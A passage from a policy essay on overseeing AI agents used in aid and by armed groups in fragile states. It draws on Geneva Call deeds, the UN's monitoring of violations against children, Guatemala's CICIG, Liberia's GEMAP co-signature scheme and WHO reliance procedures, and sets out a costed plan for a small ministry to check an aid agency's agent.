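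The clearer cases involve propaganda. In 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that supporters of Islamic State were making news bulletins with AI-generated presenters, but a video generator that someone prompts for each clip is not an agent. It is hard to find good public evidence that an armed group has used an agent to govern people, by deciding who may pass or who gets food. This might be happening unseen, since a group has no reason to announce it.

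### Signed commitments

Persuasion may be the only tool left for dealing with an armed group that runs its own agent. Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation, has used it with armed groups since 2000. These groups cannot join treaties, so Geneva Call asks them to sign a "deed of commitment" to a rule such as a ban on anti-personnel mines. The signatory agrees to monitoring, and the government of the canton of Geneva keeps the document. Later deeds cover child protection, sexual violence, health care and hunger.

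More than 50 armed groups have signed the ban on mines, and signatories have destroyed thousands of stockpiled mines. Alleged violations can also be investigated. In 2009 Geneva Call sent a mission to the Philippines to look into allegations that the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a signatory, had used mines. But groups choose whether to sign, and those that want recognition or no longer need mines are the most likely to sign. Some signatories would probably have given up mines anyway.

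The UN has a tougher system for abuses against children. Under a 2005 Security Council resolution, UN teams collect and verify reports of six kinds of violation, including killing, recruitment and denial of humanitarian access. Most of the six can put a government or armed group on a list that the Secretary-General publishes each year. To get off the list, a party has to sign an action plan and carry it out. The Moro Islamic Liberation Front signed one in 2009, let 1,869 children leave its ranks and came off the list in 2017. It was also negotiating peace with the Philippine government for much of that time, which gave it another reason to comply.

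The Houthis also signed an action plan, in April 2022, but Human Rights Watch reported in February 2024 that their recruitment of children had increased since October 2023. Both groups faced the same mechanism, so they probably acted differently because they wanted different things from the outside world.

Either system could cover some harm from AI without new rules. If a drone kills a child, the UN can record the death without establishing whether software chose the target, which the panel in Libya could not establish. If an agent cut children off from food, that might count as denial of humanitarian access. The UN monitors that violation but does not list a party for it alone.

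A deed of commitment on AI would be harder to verify than one on mines. Inspectors can watch a group blow up its stockpile, but if they watch it remove an agent's permission to order arrests, the group can restore that permission after they leave. A promise about the group's conduct would therefore be more useful than one about its software. The commander could promise that his men will not use food distribution lists to find people, and that a named officer will answer for every detention. Released prisoners and their families could then say whether the group had kept its word, though nobody has tested such a deed.

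### Engaging or refusing

All of this requires talking to the group. One serious objection is that a meeting, a permit or a signed agreement makes the group look like a government. Article 3 of the 1949 Geneva Conventions, which binds armed groups in civil wars, offers some reassurance. It provides that applying its rules "shall not affect the legal status of the Parties to the conflict". The WFP's evaluation was similarly careful in its wording, calling the Houthis "the Sana'a-based authorities".

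Such wording settles the legal question better than the political one. Families who see an agency official waiting outside a commander's office may well conclude that the commander is in charge. The agency can limit this effect by making the same offer to every authority in the area and publishing the terms. It should not let the group take credit for the food or for the correction of a mistake.

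Sanctions law is the more immediate problem for many organisations. The United States designated the Houthis a foreign terrorist organisation in March 2025, which makes it a crime to knowingly give them "material support". In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the US Supreme Court held that this can include training a listed group to use international law peacefully. An American charity that taught a Houthi office to audit an AI agent might therefore commit a crime, even if the training protected families. In 2022 the Security Council exempted humanitarian payments and supplies from UN asset freezes, but this does not override American criminal law, and it is doubtful whether access to an agent would count as humanitarian supplies. The agency and its provider both need legal advice before the first meeting.

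Refusing an armed group's demands also harms people. Severe food deprivation rose in northern Yemen after the WFP stopped distributing food. Refusing is also easiest for people who can leave the country. Every UN and aid worker whom Human Rights Watch counted in Houthi detention in February 2026 was Yemeni. The evaluation found that the WFP's local partners often had to manage the risks and negotiate access themselves, without consistent support. The person who refuses a commander's demands should be someone whose family does not live under his control.

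The choice is easier if the agency separates talking to the group from giving it access to the agent. Talking to the group about safe passage is usually unavoidable, and the agency can discuss how the agent works without giving anyone a password. It could demonstrate the agent on invented households, share delayed village totals where the table's test allows, and invite the group to report places where food did not arrive. It should refuse requests for names, messages or the power to edit. These terms would not have satisfied the Houthis if they wanted control of the register, and may not satisfy the commander.

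The agency should therefore decide beforehand what it will do if the commander insists. It could switch the agent off, remove the local copies of the register and hand out food against numbered cards that show only a ration size. Staff would make more mistakes and theft would be harder to catch, so the funder must agree in advance to accept some losses. If he blocks the cards as well, the dispute is no longer about AI, and the agency faces the same decision the WFP faced in Sana'a.

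## Borrowing regulators from outside

The ministry of social affairs would be a more natural supervisor of the food register than the commander, but it has nobody who can examine an AI agent. Oversight proposals often assume that a state can build the capacity it lacks or borrow it. Building it is slow, and even the EU's AI Office has trouble hiring specialists. A government can borrow capacity by delegating powers to an outside body, relying on a stronger regulator's findings, or sharing a regulator with its neighbours. Governments have tried all three, mostly in fields other than AI.

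### Delegating powers

In *Governance Delegation Agreements*, Matanock (2014) studied treaties under which a government lets outsiders exercise some of its legal authority for a fixed period. The outsiders can overrule local officials under full delegation and share decisions with them under partial delegation. Matanock argues that governments give up only as much authority as they have to, so the weakest states delegate the most. Outsiders with full authority can take on complex tasks because they don't have to work through offices that barely function.

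In 2003 the Solomon Islands had an empty treasury and a police force that militias had largely taken over. It invited an Australian-led mission of more than 2,000 people, which took command of policing and also worked in the courts and the treasury. Homicides fell from 17.6 per 100,000 people in 2003 to 4.3 in 2004, and stayed low through 2008. Papua New Guinea, which had a stronger government, resisted a similar arrangement and settled for Australian officials who made decisions jointly with local ones. Its homicide rate showed no comparable drop.

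This fits Matanock's argument, but the two cases differed in scale as well as authority. The Solomon Islands had fewer than half a million people and a mission projected to cost $1 billion. Papua New Guinea had almost six million people and received a much smaller programme.

### Guatemala's commission against impunity

Guatemala delegated only part of a prosecutor's role to an outside body. Its courts had rejected an earlier plan because the constitution reserved prosecution for the state. The UN-backed commission that began work in 2007 could therefore investigate, but appear in court only alongside Guatemalan prosecutors. It had about 200 staff and a budget of $20 million a year.

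By early 2011, the commission had won convictions in 7 of the 11 cases it had helped to prosecute. In 2008, about 2% of Guatemalan murder cases with charges had ended in conviction. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the official 2% rate compares a year's convictions with cases from the same year, but the gap is very large. By the time the commission closed, prosecutors had charged 660 people in its cases, according to OCCRP's *Guatemala 'Captured' by Corruption*, and it had won 400 convictions, according to the Red Deer Advocate.

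The commission's effect on violence is disputed. Matanock found no clear break in Guatemala's homicide rate after 2007, either over time or in comparison with El Salvador and Honduras. Crisis Group's *Curtain Falls on Guatemala’s International Commission against Impunity* (2019) estimates that the commission helped prevent more than 4,500 homicides between 2007 and 2017. Crisis Group had more years of data, but it also supported the commission. Neither comparison is conclusive, because a drug war was changing murder rates across the region at the same time.

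The commission lost its political protection after it began investigating President Jimmy Morales and his family in 2017. Morales declared its head unwelcome in the country and then refused to renew its mandate. About 70% of Guatemalans supported the commission, but the United States, its largest donor, did not oppose these moves. The commission closed in September 2019.

It left behind a witness protection programme, special courts for dangerous cases and a prosecutor's office dedicated to fighting impunity. These still depended on whoever ran the justice system. Under Attorney General Consuelo Porras, the prosecution service stifled corruption cases and drove many officials into exile, according to ABC News' *Guatemala’s new attorney general vows to dismantle predecessor’s 'repressive' legacy* (2026). Porras denies the accusations. Gabriel García Luna, who replaced her in May 2026, is reopening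 some cases and says she dismissed between 800 and 1,000 employees. But *Cambió el MP con García Luna, pero no el tablero* (España, 2026) reports that judges whose conduct critics questioned during the Porras years remain in the courts.

A foreign body that audited aid agencies' AI agents would threaten few politicians, but one that examined an agent used by the police or the president's office might end the way the commission did. The local staff who had helped it would still be living in the country and could face retaliation.

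### Liberia's second signature

Liberia gave outsiders a narrower power. Under its Governance and Economic Management Assistance Program, foreign experts in the finance ministry, the central bank and several state companies had to sign payments alongside Liberian officials. The transitional government agreed to this in September 2005, after audits revealed widespread corruption. UNMIL, the UN mission in Liberia, says the government gave in only when it realised that donors might halt all aid.

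Cohen, Mohan and colleagues (2010) report in *Final Evaluation of USAID GEMAP Activities* that the experts withheld the second signature from anything outside the budget or without paperwork. They also replaced cash wages with cheques paid into bank accounts, which made it harder to collect pay for employees who did not exist. Revenue rose by 37% in the first year, after the finance ministry began using bank payment slips. Closer monitoring of fuel purchases saved an estimated $9.5 million in 2009.

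USAID commissioned this evaluation of its own work, and other reforms were under way. At a 2008 meeting, finance minister Antoinette Sayeh said it was hard to separate the programme's effect from that of President Ellen Johnson Sirleaf's reforms, according to USIP's *Is Liberia's Governance and Economic Management Assistance Program a "Necessary Intrusion?"*. A participant in the negotiations said at the same meeting that the programme had made little progress before Sirleaf took office.

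Liberian controllers took over the second signature in autumn 2009. Monitors found no slippage in the next six months, which is a short test. *Veneers of governance* (Coleman and Spatz, 2022) found that Liberia's governance scores had been falling since 2015. It describes officials who hold the required meetings, keep minutes and complete every form, and use this paperwork to make fraudulent deals look proper. The decline suggests that procedures can outlast the willingness to use them honestly, but it does not prove that the programme failed, since it began years after the experts had left.

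Requiring a second signature could work quite well for AI agents. The software behind the food register could block any new permission for an agent until both a ministry official and an outside specialist had approved it. Such changes would probably be fairly rare, so one specialist could cover several agencies. To avoid a veneer of oversight like Liberia's, both people should watch the agent handle test requests before they sign, because they would learn very little from a completed form.

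The arrangement would still need political support. Ciorciari, in *Sovereignty Sharing in Fragile States*, compared courts, police missions and financial controls, including the programmes in Guatemala and Liberia. Such ventures could often provide a useful service for a while but rarely produced lasting reform, partly because national leaders could withdraw consent once they no longer needed outside help.

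### How medicines regulators rely on each other

Relying on another regulator's work means giving up much less authority. Medicines regulators do this routinely because so many of them are weak. Mubangizi (2023), who heads the prequalification unit at the World Health Organization (WHO), reports in *Reliance and Collaborative Registration Procedure* that more than 70% of national regulators perform their functions inadequately. The unit assesses medicines and vaccines for quality, safety and efficacy and inspects the factories that make them.

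A prequalified medicine still needs approval in each country where the manufacturer wants to sell it. Under WHO's collaborative procedure, the manufacturer sends the national regulator the same technical file that WHO has already assessed. The regulator can then read the complete assessment and inspection reports on a secure website, including confidential material that the public versions omit (WHO 2018). WHO does not charge for this. WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for medical products* says the regulator aims to decide within 90 working days. Rethink Priorities' *An overview of WHO Prequalification* puts the median decision time at 90 days, compared with about two years by the ordinary route, but notes that countries still make limited use of the procedure.

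A similar procedure covers medicines that a strong regulator has approved. The European Medicines Agency, for instance, shares its assessments with authorities with few resources.

The national regulator keeps the final decision. According to WHO (2017), it can accept WHO's conclusion, verify parts of it, carry out a second review, or reach a different conclusion and give reasons. A regulator with a handful of staff can therefore spend its time on local questions, such as whether the label is in the right language, and leave the factory inspection to people with the expertise.

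### Where an agent differs from a pill

The procedure depends on each country registering the same medicine that WHO assessed. WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for prequalified medicines and vaccines* requires the registered product to match the prequalified one in all essential features, and WHO and national regulators can share the work of assessing later changes. Tablets leave the factory with the same ingredients wherever they are sent, though heat or poor storage can spoil them.

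An AI agent may share only its model with the version a foreign assessor tested. The agency in the district wrote its own instructions, connected the agent to its own register and let it remove households. Families write in their own languages and have their own ways of saying that a brother has gone to look for work. An assessor abroad could test the model for months and never see the fault that caused the woman's family to lose its food.

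Even the model may change, since a provider can update one that it hosts. The ministry would have to trust the provider to report the update. An open-weight model is easier to check in this one respect, because the ministry can compare a hash of the model's files with the one in the foreign report. If the deployer has trained the model further, the hashes will differ, and the report may no longer apply.

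The table divides the checks on this basis. It is an inference from the medicines procedure and from how agents work.

| Check | Who should do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security of the model and its resistance to known attacks | Borrow | Every deployer of that version shares the same weaknesses |
| General safety tests, such as whether the model helps people make weapons | Borrow | Few ministries have the expertise, and the answer depends mostly on the model |
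| Instructions and permissions | Local | Each deployer chooses its own |
| Behaviour in local languages | Local, unless a shared test covers the language | Good results in English may not carry over |
| Effects on records and services | Local | They depend on the register, the staff and what reaches the village |
| Updates | Both | The provider knows when the model changes, and the deployer knows when the tools or permissions change |

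The ministry also needs a thorough report to borrow. Because the EU lets most providers of high-risk systems assess their own products, European authorities may have no independent assessment to share. Public institutes test some models, but a published summary might leave out the failures a ministry most needs to know about. A secure website like WHO's would help, though AI companies would have to accept that officials in many countries could read about their models' weaknesses.

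### Pooling a regulator in Africa

Countries with few specialists could also share them. The African Union (AU) adopted a Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy in 2024, which encourages governments to develop national policies and cooperate on AI. The strategy is not a treaty, so it gives the AU no power to inspect an agent or fine a company. *Priorities for Africa* (Tombe and Kilungu, 2026) calls it an important starting point, but argues that it needs strong national institutions behind it and that governments should set up their own AI oversight.

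That is a serious problem for a plan meant to help countries without strong institutions. Where governments in the Global South have AI frameworks, Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation in only 45% of cases. A regional strategy could easily go unimplemented too.

Some regional bodies have enforcement powers in narrower fields. COMESA's competition commission, which is investigating the WhatsApp terms, can act against a company that might ignore one small member state. But competition law would not help a family that an agent had removed from a food register. A regional AI regulator would need its own legal mandate, and each government would have to give up some control to create that regulator.

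Sharing tools would be quicker. People speak Somali in Somalia, Ethiopia, Kenya and Djibouti, and Hausa in Nigeria and Niger, so one well-made set of test messages in either language could serve several ministries if each added its own place names and spellings. Neighbouring governments could also share auditors, keep a common record of faults and negotiate with providers together. Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme argues in a foreword to the index that such cooperation would let poorer countries negotiate global standards instead of inheriting them.

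Kenya belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, which governments launched in November 2024. Membership gives its officials contact with better-funded institutes and a chance to influence what they test. The network's joint exercise on agents, for example, included Kiswahili. But membership does not let Kenya inspect a foreign provider or give it authority over agents in neighbouring countries. It may also be of little help in Kenya's north-east, where many people speak Somali, because the exercise did not cover that language.

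A regional body made up of governments may also be reluctant to investigate its own members. Tombe and Kilungu describe networks of accounts that spread pro-government messages with AI-generated images during Kenya's 2024 protests, and they criticise the government for shutting down the internet. They also describe a former Ethiopian minister sharing an AI-generated video that urged Ethiopia to acquire an Eritrean port. Such a body should therefore accept complaints directly from citizens and local organisations, as COMESA's commission did over WhatsApp.

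### A ministry with three staff

Suppose the ministry in the district can spare three people to oversee AI agents. The aid agency wants to let its agent remove departed households without human approval. A foreign institute has tested the underlying model and shared its full report. The ministry accepts the report's findings on security and general safety, then asks for a one-month trial in which agency staff approve every removal the agent proposes.

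The ministry's own check has five parts. The times are estimates, allowing ten minutes for each test message and 20 for each phone call.

| Local check | Staff time | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the model and version in the foreign report with those in the agency's system | 4 hours | The provider may change a hosted model without saying so |
| On a copy of the register, ask the agent to do 20 things it should refuse or pass to staff | 6 hours | Tricks that nobody thought to try; differences between the copy and the real register |
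| Send 59 messages about changes in a household in each of two languages | 20 hours | Other languages; faults that affect fewer than about 5% of messages |
| Phone 30 families that the agent proposed to remove during the trial | 10 hours | Families without phones or afraid to talk; changes the agent should have made but didn't |
| Write the decision, its conditions and the date of the next check | 5 hours | The agency may ignore it |

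The check takes 45 hours, or two working days for the three staff. The phone calls would probably expose a serious problem: if one in ten of the proposed removals were wrong, 30 calls would have a 96% chance of reaching at least one family wrongly proposed for removal. If one in 50 were wrong, the chance would be only 45%, so finding no errors would not justify letting the agent remove families unsupervised. The ministry could let the agent correct addresses by itself but still require human approval for removals.

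Updates would take up more of the ministry's time than first approvals. Repeating the first three checks takes 30 hours. With monthly updates, one agent would need 45 + (11 × 30) = 375 hours a year, so three people who each work 1,650 hours a year could cover 13 agents if they did nothing else. With quarterly updates, they could cover 36. The ministry should therefore ask agencies to combine routine updates, but let them install urgent security fixes immediately and test them afterwards.

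The funder could give the ministry's decision some force by making its approval a condition of the grant. An official might then delay approval in the hope of a bribe, so the grant should set a deadline. If the ministry missed the deadline, an independent auditor could run the same five checks. The auditor should also run them whenever the ministry itself is the deployer.

### Dependence and consent

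Borrowing may leave a country permanently dependent on outsiders, because foreign assessments, like a funder's own audits, weaken the case for hiring local specialists. Liberia's experience is somewhat reassuring because local controllers took over the second signature. But Cohen and colleagues heard widespread criticism that formal training had started too late. Most early training had happened on the job, and ministries still lacked enough trained staff as the programme neared its end.

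The three officials should therefore run the local check themselves from the beginning, with an outside specialist beside them for the first few agents. The ministry should own the test messages and results so that it can continue the checks if the specialist leaves. Staff at medicines regulators can learn in a similar way by studying WHO's reports as examples of good assessments. The ministry would still depend on others to test the security of an advanced model. That dependence is likely to last, and most rich countries share it to some degree.

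A second objection is that outside rules lack local consent. Krasner and Risse conclude that agreements a government negotiates are more likely to succeed than arrangements that outsiders impose. They cite the political scientists David Lake and Christopher Fariss, who found no relationship between international trusteeships, in which outsiders govern directly, and better public services. Matanock found that war returned in four of 15 cases with a UN peacekeeping mission that had the host government's consent, compared with nine of 15 similar cases without such a mission.

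This evidence supports the conclusion less directly than it appears. Matanock compared missions that had consent with no mission, not with missions imposed by outsiders. Lake and Fariss measured a different outcome, public services. Matanock's result is also fragile because it rests on only 30 cases. The difference is no longer statistically significant under another researcher's classification of three countries. Governments that agree to outside help may also be easier to help.

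Consent can be hard to recognise, too. Liberia's transitional government signed under threat of losing all its aid, yet the programme did well once a president who wanted it took office. According to Sayeh, many Liberians still felt that foreigners had imposed it. Guatemalans largely supported their commission, but their president closed it. A borrowed overseer needs support from the people in power to keep working, but it also needs public support to justify its continuing.

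The ministry's signature would not show that families in the district had agreed to anything. Before the trial, officials could ask people in several villages which changes they would let the agent make without a human check, and publish the answers with the ministry's decision. The agreement with the foreign institute should run for a fixed period, let the ministry reject the institute's conclusions, and say what happens if the reports stop coming. The simplest fallback is for the agent to return to proposing changes for agency staff to approve, which staff will have practised during the trial.
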